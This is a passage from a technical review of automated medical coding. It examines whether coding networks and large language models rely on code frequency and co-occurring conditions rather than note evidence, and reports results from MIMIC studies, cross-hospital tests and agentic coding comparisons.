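Human coders use medical knowledge of comorbidity, the tendency of diseases to occur together, to interpret evidence that is already in a note. The abbreviation "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Atrial fibrillation in the same note makes mitral stenosis more likely.

Co-occurrence can help a system remove doubtful codes as well as add new ones. *A Method for Modeling Co-Occurrence Propensity of Clinical Codes* (2015) suggests that a system should lower its confidence in a procedure code if it can't find any of the diagnoses that normally justify the procedure.

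The dispute is about codes that a model adds only because the patient has a condition that usually accompanies them. A code on a hospital bill needs support in the patient's record, however likely the condition may be. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that its models tended to add plausible but unnecessary codes. It considers this preferable to missing codes, since human coders can delete an extra code more easily than they can spot a missing one. That argument assumes that coders carefully review every code, but they may be most likely to overlook an error when the code fits the patient's other diagnoses.

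Better F1 scores can't settle the dispute, because F1 also rewards correct guesses that the note doesn't support. In the invented diabetes data, 300 notes are labeled I10 without mentioning high blood pressure, and a model that guesses I10 from diabetes gets credit for all of them. Gains on rare codes could include guesses of this kind.

A more informative test is whether the model still assigns the code when the companion condition is present and the coded condition is absent. For high blood pressure, this means collecting notes that document diabetes but contain no evidence of high blood pressure, and counting how often the model assigns I10. Someone has to read the notes to confirm the absence, because the Danish review showed that coders often leave out high blood pressure.

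The test also needs comparison notes with neither condition, since language models sometimes add codes, such as those for the place where an accident happened, without any cue. If the model assigns I10 much more often to the notes with diabetes, and the probability of I10 drops when an edit removes the diabetes, the model is using diabetes as a substitute for evidence of hypertension. In the "MS" example, by contrast, removing "MS" should eliminate the prediction even if atrial fibrillation stays in the note.

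The drug-use experiment comes close to this test because it compares notes with and without a companion condition when drug use is undocumented. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used MIMIC-III records to try a variation. They chose diagnoses absent from a patient's codes and notes, and had a language model insert each one into a note as an unconfirmed possibility. Some of these diagnoses often occur with the patient's main condition, and others rarely do. Another model then summarized the hospital stay.

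The summaries repeated 24.6% of the companion diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of the six summarizing models repeated companions at a higher rate. When they repeated a diagnosis, the models almost always kept it as a possibility, and they stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. A doctor who reviewed 24 cases judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be unsupported, partly because the automatic search for absent conditions could miss other names for them. The experiment also tested whether models repeat a suggestion already in the text, which is a weaker test than whether they invent a condition from its companion.

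The studies of the four correlation models report F1 and other accuracy scores, but not how often the models assign a code when the text documents only a condition that usually accompanies it. The models' gains on rare codes could therefore come from better recognition of the evidence for those codes or from better guesses based on accompanying conditions.

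## What happens when the mix of codes changes

A model that has learned its training hospital's mix of codes should do worse where the mix is different, even if doctors there word their notes in the same way. Testing on notes from the same hospital can't reveal this, because a correct guess based on the mix scores as well as a correct reading of the note. Individual codes can become more or less common, and codes that used to occur together can do so less often. These two changes affect a model's scores differently.

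### What a changed mix does to the scores

In the earlier example of a psittacosis outbreak, A70 goes from 10 to 1,000 of 40,000 notes. If the new A70 notes resemble the old ones, a model with fixed weights and a fixed threshold still finds the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of the other notes. If these shares are 60% and 0.01%, F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although the model now misses 400 patients instead of 4. F1 therefore doesn't show that the model's probabilities are out of date.

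F1 can also fall even if the model uses no shortcut. A model that finds 80% of the notes with a code and wrongly flags 2% of the rest has an F1 of 0.87 if the code applies to 40% of notes, and 0.73 if it applies to 5%.

A change in which codes occur together is a more revealing test. For example, a network might assign I10 (high blood pressure) to every diabetic patient and to nobody else. It could then be tested at a second hospital that has as many patients with each condition as the first, but where the two conditions are unrelated.

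| | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients who have I10 | 6,000 of 8,000 | 3,200 of 8,000 |
| Share of I10 notes found | 37.5% | 20% |
| Share of other notes wrongly given I10 | 8.3% | 20% |

At the second hospital, the network flags patients with and without high blood pressure equally often, so its predictions don't help identify who has the condition. A network that relies on mentions of high blood pressure would have the same recall and false-positive rate as at the first hospital.

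### Patients with unusual codes

A single hospital already contains groups of patients with different mixes of codes. Shim, Lowet and colleagues (2022), in *An exploratory data analysis*, retrained a convolutional network with label-wise attention on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III. They then compared its scores across 16 overlapping groups, defined by sex, age, ethnicity or type of insurance. To measure how unusual a group's codes are, they used a label distance:

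D = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − u·vᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖vᵢ‖)]

Here vᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the 50 codes patient i has, u is the average of these lists over the whole dataset, and N is the number of patients in the group. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between vᵢ and u. The distance is closer to 1 when a patient's codes are less typical.

The age groups differed most. The F1 in the table is an average of scores calculated separately for each patient.

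| Age | Share of training notes | Label distance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 3.7% | 0.746 | 48.2% |
| 30–49 | 14.2% | 0.684 | 52.4% |
| 50–69 | 36.3% | 0.610 | 60.9% |
| 70–89 | 34.9% | 0.564 | 63.6% |
| 90 and over | 5.3% | 0.560 | 65.0% |

The oldest group was almost as small as the youngest but had the highest score. Across all groups, the correlation between a group's size and its F1 was weak and not statistically significant (0.43, p = 0.09). The correlation between label distance and F1 was −0.95.

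Part of that correlation may come from the number of codes per patient. If all 50 codes were equally common, a patient with n of them would have a distance of 1 − √(n/50), whichever codes they were. The distance would be 0.80 for two codes and 0.60 for eight. Older patients in these data have more codes, so they would look more typical even if young and old patients had the same mix. F1 also tends to be lower when there are fewer correct codes to find, as in the example with 40% and 5%.

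The network's false-positive rate was 2.9% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 5.0% for those aged 70 to 89. It therefore does not appear to assign common codes by default, since a model that did so would give wrong codes to young patients at least as often as to older ones. The network missed more of the young patients' codes (46.2%, against 34.1% for the over-90s), but that difference was not quite significant.

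In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MIMIC-IV. They used the 100 most common codes and three language models pretrained on clinical text (ClinicalBERT, GatorTron and Clinical Longformer). They measured the distance between a group's average list of codes and the overall average. This measure avoids the problem with the number of codes because it depends on the angle between the two averages, which stays the same when every code's share in a group is halved.

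Patients aged 18 to 29 again stood out, with a distance from the whole of 0.357. No other age, sex, ethnic or insurance group exceeded 0.095. All three models scored 11 to 12 points lower in macro-F1 on this group than they did overall. The correlation analysis covered only Clinical Longformer, whose macro-F1 correlated strongly with a group's distance (−0.973) but not significantly with its share of the data (0.37). Patients over 90 made up 3.3% of the data but had the highest micro-F1, at 74.1%. Jones and colleagues conclude that similarity to the majority may matter more than imbalance.

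That correlation looks as strong as it does largely because of the youngest patients. Leaving them out weakens it to about −0.77, based on the published figures. Among ten groups defined by ethnicity and sex, the correlation was −0.61 and not significant, while among 15 defined by insurance and ethnicity it was −0.71 and significant. Distance also does not explain some of the differences in micro-F1. Patients aged 30 to 49 and those over 90 are almost equally far from the average (0.095 and 0.092), yet their micro-F1 scores are 66.3% and 74.1%.

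"Imbalance" in that conclusion means the unequal size of patient groups, so the conclusion doesn't imply that unequal code frequency is harmless. A group far from the average has relatively many codes that are uncommon in the dataset as a whole, so the model was trained on fewer examples of them. This scarcity would produce the same correlation as a frequency shortcut, and so would a tendency for young patients' conditions to be harder to code. Both studies also used only the most common codes, which leaves out the long tail.

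### From one hospital to another

Moving a model to another hospital changes the mix of codes, and usually also the wording, the patients and the coders' habits. A drop in the score could come from any of these, and a steady score can be misleading. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) shows this with models that predict complications from intensive-care measurements instead of notes. The models generally did worse on data from a new source, sometimes by more than 0.2 in AUC. One model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed to transfer well to MIMIC, with an AUC of 0.749. But a model trained on MIMIC itself reached 0.824, so the imported model performed well below what was possible with that data. The study recommends always training such a reference model when the new hospital has enough data.

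The few tests with clinical text look more favorable. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) applied models trained on MIMIC-III to 1,118 notes from another collection, without further training. Their AUC for ICD-9 diagnoses was comparable to that on MIMIC-III, despite differences in the notes' structure and style. However, the test covered only five codes, and AUC isn't affected when a code's offset reflects an outdated count. This error shifts the code's score by the same amount in every note, so the ranking of the notes stays the same.

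*Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* is a better test of a changed mix. The researchers trained a language model to identify heart operations from surgeons' notes at a main hospital, then applied it to two satellite hospitals, which did many more coronary bypass operations and far fewer valve procedures. Neither AUC nor F1 differed significantly between sites. If the model had relied heavily on how common each operation was at the main hospital, its F1 should have dropped at the satellites. But the hospitals belong to one health system, and a surgeon's report normally names the operation, so guessing from how common each operation was would have helped little.

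In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested full ICD-10 coding at two Taiwanese hospitals. They fine-tuned a language model on discharge summaries from Kaohsiung and used it in Taitung without retraining. It beat language models without this fine-tuning at both hospitals, but that comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost in the move. The two hospitals are well suited to measuring that loss because they use the same structured template, with a separate section for discharge diagnoses, so layout should differ little while the mix of codes varies.

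### Notes from two sources

Researchers can control the mix more precisely by combining notes from two sources and choosing which ones go into the training and test sets. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, using 4,405 social history sections, the same part of the note as in the drug-use experiment. Some came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, of whom 41.1% had documented drug abuse. The rest came from MIMIC-III, where the figure was 19.8%. The gap probably reflects how the annotators selected the notes more than real differences between the patients.

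A classifier could exploit this gap by recognizing the Washington style of writing and leaning toward "drug abuse" for those notes. To test this, the team trained simple classifiers on data in which 50% of Washington notes and 20% of MIMIC notes were positive. They then varied these two percentages in the test set without altering the wording of the notes, and kept the overall share of positives and the share of notes from each source the same as in training.

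Scores still depended on where the positives came from. For a classifier that uses only which words are present, the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision at every level of recall, ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. It fell as more of the positives came from MIMIC, contrary to the training pattern. An adjusted version, which received the source as an extra input and then averaged its predictions over both possible sources, stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. When the test set exaggerated the training pattern, with even more positives from Washington, the unadjusted classifier scored slightly better, as one would expect if it relied on a shortcut.

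Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether representations from large pretrained models prevent the problem in a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*. They measured how steeply the score fell as the test mix moved away from the training mix. At one setting, the slope was 0.028 for a compact language model, 0.013 for Llama 2 and 0.016 for the plain list of words. Llama 2 was only slightly steadier than the word list, which ignores word order and context.

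In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used a stronger skew and trained the networks directly on the task. In training, one source had four times the share of positives of the other. In testing, the ratio ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. Accuracy on the group of texts the networks classified least accurately changed almost linearly with the shift, both on the same social history notes and when the networks predicted patients' deaths from MIMIC-III notes or detected hate speech. The size of the shift explained 86% to 97% of the variation in this accuracy.

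The networks were the same in all of these tests, but the later test sets contained more notes on which the source was misleading. Accuracy on the original mix did not reliably predict accuracy on the reversed one. The gap between the two was present throughout training, so stopping earlier or later would not have closed it.

The study also provides evidence that the skew caused some of the errors. With the ratio reversed, worst-group accuracy was 0.83 for drug abuse and 0.37 for death. Retraining on data without the link between source and label raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.47. The remaining errors on death may be due more to the difficulty of the task, because the outcome is seldom as explicit in a note as drug use is.

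These are yes-or-no tasks with two sources, whereas medical coding can involve thousands of codes. Tan, Sheng and colleagues warn that rare categories make the method much harder to apply, because the rarest combination of category and source limits how many notes a balanced sample can contain. A code with ten notes, nine of them from one department, would leave almost nothing to train on.

### Retraining at several strengths of skew

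If a skew causes a shortcut, strengthening the skew should strengthen the shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues looked for this effect in chest X-rays in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). The task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the possible shortcut was the patient's age.

They made three training sets. In the original set, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without it. In the balanced set the ages roughly matched, and in the biased set the gap was 11.2 years. They trained 125 networks on each set, giving each network a second output that predicted age. By strengthening or reversing the training signal from this output, they controlled how much information about age each network retained. They measured how strongly each network's error rates varied with age. If a network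 uses age as a shortcut, removing information about age should make its error rates vary less with age.

| Training set | Correlation between loss of age information and uneven errors | p |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.668 | under 0.001 |

The response is graded, as a causal effect should be. Average AUC, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal the problem, since it was highest on the biased set (0.901, compared with 0.882 on the original). The experiment also shows that being able to predict a patient's age is different from relying on it. Among networks that could predict age equally well, error rates varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

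A strong skew didn't always produce a detectable shortcut. In photographs of skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the networks' errors varied widely with age. But the correlation was only −0.177 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was not the main cause. This isn't far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

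*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar gradient in heart ultrasound videos. Networks could barely predict patients' race when the sexes were evenly distributed in training (AUC 0.57). As the researchers made race and sex overlap more, the AUC rose toward 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex.

Both studies used images, but the same design would work for medical codes. To test the link between diabetes and high blood pressure, researchers could build several training sets of 40,000 notes, each with 8,000 diabetes notes and 16,000 I10 notes. The share of diabetes notes with I10 would rise from 40%, where diabetes carries no information about I10, to 60%, 75% and 90%. Every model would then code the same test notes, which document diabetes but contain no evidence of high blood pressure. If the models assign I10 to more of these notes as the share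 rises, they are using diabetes to predict I10. Selecting notes for one pair of codes also changes how often other codes appear, so the researchers would need to track a few unrelated codes as controls.

To test for a frequency shortcut, the series would keep the positive notes fixed and add only negatives. With the same ten notes coded A70 (psittacosis) among 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 notes in total, the correct score without text falls from −6.9 in the smallest set to −8.3 in the largest. A model that uses the evidence correctly should therefore lower its score for a new, clearly worded psittacosis note by about 1.4 to match the lower base rate. A consistently larger drop would mean that the model penalizes rare codes too heavily. Ten notes are too few for a reliable result on one code, so the experiment would have to pool hundreds of rare codes.

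### Scoring within groups

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and a less demanding design changes only the scoring. Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling (2026), in *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction*, applied this design to peptides, short protein fragments, some of which provoke an immune response. Their data came from many viruses, bacteria and other sources, and the share of positives varied widely between sources. For example, most peptides from one herpesvirus were positive, and most from the vaccinia virus were negative. A network could therefore score well by recognizing a peptide's source and predicting the most common label for that source.

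Within a single source, this strategy is useless, because every peptide gets the same answer. The team therefore calculated the AUC separately in each group and averaged the results:

adjusted AUC = Σₖ wₖ AUCₖ / Σₖ wₖ

The weight wₖ reflects the size of group k, with a correction for peptides that belong to several groups. Grouping by source lowered the AUC by 0.06, as did grouping by the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells. Combining the two groupings lowered it by a further 0.07. The network got most of the minority-label peptides wrong in both of the largest sources, which confirmed the explanation. When the team trained a network to conceal a peptide's source, the gap between the ordinary and the source-adjusted AUC almost disappeared.

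For medical codes, the groups could be departments, note templates or co-occurring conditions. The network that predicts I10 from diabetes alone has an AUC of 0.65 at the training hospital. Its AUC is 0.50 both among diabetic patients and among the rest, because it gives everyone in each group the same score. Likewise, the AUC of the chest X-ray rule that ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate would fall from 0.861 to 0.50 within each hospital.

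The code can also serve as the group. Some studies pool all pairs of notes and codes before calculating AUC, which rewards a model for ranking common codes above rare ones. A model that gives every note the same scores, the label priors of 40% for I10 and 0.025% for A70, has a pooled AUC of 0.81 but an AUC of 0.50 on each code.

Within-group scoring requires every group to contain notes with and without the code, which rules out many rare codes unless researchers merge groups. Scores can also be lower within groups without any shortcut, because patients in the same department may be more alike and so harder to tell apart. Because AUC depends only on ranking, the method can detect reliance on a department or a co-occurring condition but not an offset that is too low for a rare code.

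## Large language models as a comparison

Retraining and regrouping compare a coding network with itself. Another approach is to give the same notes to a general-purpose large language model, trained on a vast amount of text but not on MIMIC's notes and codes, so it has not learned how often coders at the Boston hospital used each code. If it correctly assigns A70 (psittacosis) to a note where PLM-ICD missed the code, the note must have contained enough information, so the case was not inherently hard.

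The language model's success doesn't show whether PLM-ICD failed because of a frequency shortcut or a lack of examples. The language model's training data probably included textbooks and articles about the disease, which gives it an advantage with both problems. Its failures are harder to interpret, because a model can identify a diagnosis correctly and still fail to recall the code for it.

### 150 notes grouped by their rarest code

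In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 150 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV test data, in three groups of 50 based on how often the rarest code in each summary occurred in the training data: at most 100 times, 101 to 1,000 times, or more than 1,000 times. They scored codes in the same three frequency bins. Each missed or wrongly added code counts in its own bin, so a system that replaces a rare code with a common one loses recall in the rare bin and precision in the common bin.

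The comparison used a PLM-ICD model trained on MIMIC-IV, with the threshold set to 0.45, the value that gave the best micro-F1. The language models were tested in two setups. In the first, CodeSeeker, the program from *Code Like Humans*, always follows the same four steps. First, the language model copies out passages that might justify a code. Second, a search finds the closest terms in the ICD's alphabetical index, which coders use to get from a medical term to a code, and the model picks the terms that fit. Third, the model checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for their chapter. Fourth, it removes codes that conflict. In the second setup, a free-form agent, the model decides when to search the index, read a code's full entry or consult the guidelines. It can submit only codes that its searches have returned.

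The table shows micro-F1 in each bin.

| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| CodeSeeker with GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Free-form agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 |
| Free-form agent, GLM-5 Turbo | 0.304 | 0.357 | 0.554 |
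| Free-form agent, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.546 |
| Free-form agent, Kimi K2.5 | 0.217 | 0.314 | 0.493 |
| Free-form agent, Mistral Large 3 | 0.209 | 0.275 | 0.485 |

PLM-ICD scored 0.43 lower on rare codes than on common ones, while CodeSeeker with Opus scored only 0.05 lower. The 95% confidence intervals for their rare-code scores are far apart (0.17 to 0.28 for PLM-ICD and 0.50 to 0.61 for CodeSeeker). The notes evidently contain enough information to identify many of the rare codes that PLM-ICD missed, so the difficulty of rare codes can't fully explain its low score.

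*Code Like Humans* argues that searching the index replaces the preference for common codes that a network learns from training data. The index lists rare diseases such as psittacosis as well as common ones such as hypertension. But the index can't fully explain the result of 0.560, because CodeSeeker with GPT-5.2 reached only 0.341 using the same index, and Opus as a free-form agent reached only 0.354.

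CodeSeeker's advantage was also much smaller in an earlier test. *Code Like Humans* tested the system on MDACE, records from the same Boston hospital in which human annotators linked each code to the passages that support it. The best version had a macro-F1 of 28%, against 25% for PLM-ICD, but a lower micro-F1 (43% against 48%). Both systems chose from about 1,000 codes. When a smaller version had to choose from all 70,000, its macro-F1 fell from 24% to 14%, so the length of the code list can matter more than the choice of system.

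All six free-form agents also did worse on rare codes than on common ones, by 0.21 to 0.28. That is half to two-thirds of PLM-ICD's gap, even though these models never trained on MIMIC's code counts. For Opus, most of the gap comes from wrongly added codes. It found 40% of the rare codes, 39% of the uncommon ones and 51% of the common ones, but its precision was 32%, 47% and 67%. Part of this may be due to the scoring, because a wrong code that never occurs in the training data has a count of zero and so is presumably counted as rare. PLM-ICD can't make that mistake, because it predicts only codes from its training data.

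The sample is small. The grouping depends on each note's rarest code, so all 233 rare codes come from the same 50 notes. "Rare" also includes codes with up to 100 training examples, about where the curve in the 2023 replication study levels off. The result therefore provides little evidence about codes with fewer than ten examples, which make up most of the list.

### Coding without reference tools

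Yock and colleagues also had three of the models assign codes from memory, using the same notes and prompt but no tools.

| Model | Rare, with tools | Rare, from memory | Common, with tools | Common, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.182 | 0.577 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.281 | 0.153 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.554 | 0.513 |

When they coded from memory, without the reference tools, all three models scored below PLM-ICD's 0.227 on rare codes. Having no exposure to MIMIC's code counts was therefore not enough to beat PLM-ICD, and the agents' advantage on rare codes depended on the tools.

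The tools mainly kept Opus from adding wrong codes. It found 32% of the rare codes from memory and 40% with tools, while its precision rose from 13% to 32%. These figures work out to about 516 wrongly added rare codes from memory and about 200 with tools. Opus apparently recognized many of the rare conditions in the notes without help. A model that recognizes a condition but misremembers its code misses the right code and adds a wrong one, and looking up the code can fix both errors.

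The models didn't always submit the codes they found in the index. Opus came across 59% of the rare codes in its searches but submitted only 40%. In another experiment, the researchers gave the agents PLM-ICD's suggestions as a starting point. Opus then made 31% fewer index searches and did worse on rare codes. GPT-5.2, which had found only 49% of the rare codes by itself, did better with the suggestions. A biased list of candidates can evidently help a model that searches too little, but it may worsen the results of a model that already searches enough.

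PLM-ICD has its own advantage because it trained on the decisions of the same hospital's coders. In one note, the discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Opus looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses and correctly coded both. It also coded sleep apnea from the patient's medical history, which counted as an error because the coders had left it out. The guidelines allow either choice, but PLM-ICD can learn from thousands of notes what this hospital's coders usually do.

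*From Documents to Spans* (2026) provides some evidence that this local knowledge doesn't transfer. PLM-ICD and a related network were competitive with language-model systems on MDACE but did poorly on ACI, a benchmark from outside MIMIC. The paper suggests that they had overfitted to MIMIC-IV, which supplied most of their training data. A difference in writing style could also have caused the drop.

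### Injury codes that the note barely mentions

For some codes, the result is reversed. ICD-10 guidelines call for several codes when a patient is injured. Someone who breaks a wrist falling down the stairs gets one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third, beginning with Y92, for the place where it happened. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes with injury or external-cause codes, 123 of which had a Y92 code, and scored only the 480 codes of these types.

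| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Free-form agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
| Free-form agents, other four models | 0.154–0.220 | 0.209–0.296 | 0.178–0.249 |

PLM-ICD had the highest score on uncommon and common codes without looking anything up. On rare codes, only Opus scored higher, and the difference was well within the uncertainty.

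CodeSeeker almost never assigned these codes correctly, probably because its index search doesn't find them. *Code Like Humans* had already reported that the search worked poorly for injuries and external causes, even when it received the exact passages human annotators had marked. The free-form agents had a similar problem. Their searches never returned 83% of the place codes they missed, or 86% of the missed codes for how an injury happened. Without tools, the three models found at most four of the 145 common codes in this set.

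Yock and colleagues explain that the guidelines require place codes, but a note seldom gives a coder reason to look for one. A language model that codes only what is in the note will therefore leave them out. PLM-ICD may have learned that coders at this hospital add a place code, often the same one, whenever a note describes an injury or a complication of treatment. This explanation is an inference, because the study didn't examine which words PLM-ICD relied on.

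If the inference is right, PLM-ICD predicts place codes from the conditions that usually accompany them. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the guidelines link the codes. It would become a shortcut if PLM-ICD assigned a code for a specific place the note didn't support, or kept adding place codes at a hospital where coders leave them out. Researchers could test for this with injury notes that differ only in the place they mention. If the predicted place code stays the same when the place changes, PLM-ICD isn't using that part of the note.

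The injury codes also show a limit of the whole comparison. It is valid only if the text determines the codes, so that a good reader with no knowledge of the hospital can serve as a standard. Where codes depend on rules or local habits, the language model can score low on codes that aren't hard, and PLM-ICD can score high without interpreting the text well.

### Frequencies learned from other text

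A language model not trained on MIMIC may still prefer common codes, because some codes appear more often than others in its training text. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, found signs of this in models from 2023. They extracted 15,950 ICD-10 codes from a year of records at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and asked each model to supply the code for each official description. GPT-4, the best of the models, got 33.9% of the codes right. On a sample of 200 weighted toward frequently used codes, it got 75.5% right.

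A code's frequency in the hospital's records correlated with accuracy for nearly every model and code system, although for ICD-10 code length correlated more strongly. Soroush and colleagues think that codes common in hospitals are also common in the models' training data. Some models also tended to produce the same incorrect codes. GPT-3.5 repeated its incorrect ICD-10 codes 94 times on average, compared with four times for GPT-4, but the researchers found no pattern in which codes recurred.

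The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the models had no tools and much stronger ones have replaced them. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) also acknowledges that the task was artificial, since it involved no patient notes. But the artificial task makes the result useful here because every description stated the diagnosis outright, so neither vague notes nor coders' omissions can explain why the models did worse on rare codes.

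The same effect could explain part of the gap between rare and common codes in the free-form agents. Yock and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often each code appeared in the models' pretraining data. These frequencies may differ from those in MIMIC. Psittacosis, for example, probably makes up a larger share of medical textbooks than of patients' diagnoses. Without these counts, researchers can't assume that a language model is free of frequency bias.

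More recent evidence suggests that a concept's frequency has little effect on whether large language models invent codes for it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on labeling phrases in MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a more detailed medical vocabulary than the ICD. Even when the models received the exact phrases to label, 14% to 19% of their codes didn't exist in the current US edition. The correlation between a concept's frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries and invented codes was −0.039, which was statistically significant but explained only about 0.15% of the variation.

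Many of the phrases that most often led the models to invent codes were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which are common in hospital notes. The models were also slightly more likely to invent codes for very specific concepts (correlation 0.09).

These results don't rule out a frequency shortcut. If a model gives a common code in place of a rare one, the code still exists, so the error doesn't count as an invented code. The correlation also uses raw counts, which a few very common concepts can dominate. If errors depend on the logarithm of frequency, as accuracy does in the replication study, this measure could understate the relationship. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used their own software to revise the test labels. They acknowledge that this favors their product in the accuracy comparison, though it matters less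 for checking whether a code exists.

### Language models trained on hospital codes

A language model trained on MIMIC's notes and codes does much worse on rare codes than on common ones, as PLM-ICD does. These models write the codes as text and are trained to predict each next token of the coders' list. Common codes appear in more lists, so they supply more of the training signal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, say that this training teaches the model the format of the answer and "an empirical code prior". Each new code can also depend on the codes already in the list, so the model can learn directly which codes occur together.

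*Beyond ICD Codes* reports results by code frequency for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model trained on the ICD-10 diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV. The standard version generates ordinary codes. The paper's method, SemICD, replaces each code with a short sequence of new tokens, and codes with similar meanings share the first tokens of their sequences. The table shows micro-F1.

| Occurrences in training | Number of codes | Ordinary codes | SemICD |
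|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.75% | 63.24% |
| 101–500 | 887 | 37.66% | 41.73% |
| 51–100 | 760 | 25.33% | 29.12% |
| 11–50 | 2,711 | 16.01% | 19.03% |
| 1–10 | 11,279 | 3.53% | 4.15% |

The drop from 60.75% to 3.53% shows that the problem isn't specific to label-wise attention or to making a separate yes-or-no decision for each code. But the table has no scores from before training, so it doesn't show that training made the model worse on rare codes. Small models code so poorly before training that they have little room to get worse. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family, reached a micro-F1 of at most 5.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.3% on the full MIMIC-III code list with prompting alone. Training raised these scores to 45.8% and 17.4%, so the model did learn to code, though it learned common codes best. A stronger test would measure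 whether training on MIMIC makes a model like Opus, which can already identify many rare codes, miss more of them.

Two results in *Beyond ICD Codes* suggest that a shortage of examples is part of the problem. With ordinary codes, Qwen3-4B had a macro-F1 of 11.0%, compared with 6.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, although both were trained on the same notes with the same code frequencies. The larger model may have needed fewer examples because it had learned more in pretraining. SemICD's shared tokens also let a code benefit from the examples of similar codes. Assigning the token sequences at random, so that unrelated codes shared tokens, reduced overall micro-F1 from 56.4% to 53.7%. Sharing helped most for codes with 11 to 500 examples and very little for those with ten or fewer.

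Wang and colleagues also found signs that the training objective matters. After the first stage of training, they used reinforcement learning to reward each answer by its F1 for the note. Common codes appear in more notes, so getting them right earns rewards more often. For Qwen3-4B on MIMIC-III, micro-F1 rose by 10.7 points and macro-F1 by only 2.0. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on MIMIC-IV, micro-F1 rose by 3.8 points while macro-F1 fell by 1.0. The number of examples per code hadn't changed, so scarcity can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. However, the drop in macro-F1 is small, and the larger model's macro-F1 rose on both datasets.

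*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in Llama 3-70B, trained on artificial notes that another language model had written around chosen codes. Training raised F1 for exact codes from 0.18 to 0.70. Categories with many training examples consistently scored high, while those with few ranged from poor to excellent. Cook and colleagues call this a threshold effect, in which enough examples stabilize performance but more bring little gain. They attribute the remaining errors on infrequent codes more to ambiguous documentation than to scarcity alone. The weakest categories included psychosocial circumstances, which doctors often describe only indirectly.

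Some of that variation could be chance, because the analysis included categories with as few as ten test cases. If a model correctly identifies 70% of the cases in a category of ten, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The test notes also came from the same process as the training notes. When clinical experts reviewed the labels on 100 artificial notes, the model found 86% of the codes they accepted, but only 32% of the codes it predicted were ones they had accepted.

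## Removing and editing the text to see whether the model reads it

Comparing a coding network with a language model shows which codes the network misses, but not which words it relied on to assign codes. Researchers can investigate this by editing a note and running the network again. The network's weights stay fixed, so any change in a code's probability must come from the edit, though it can be hard to tell what else the edit changed.

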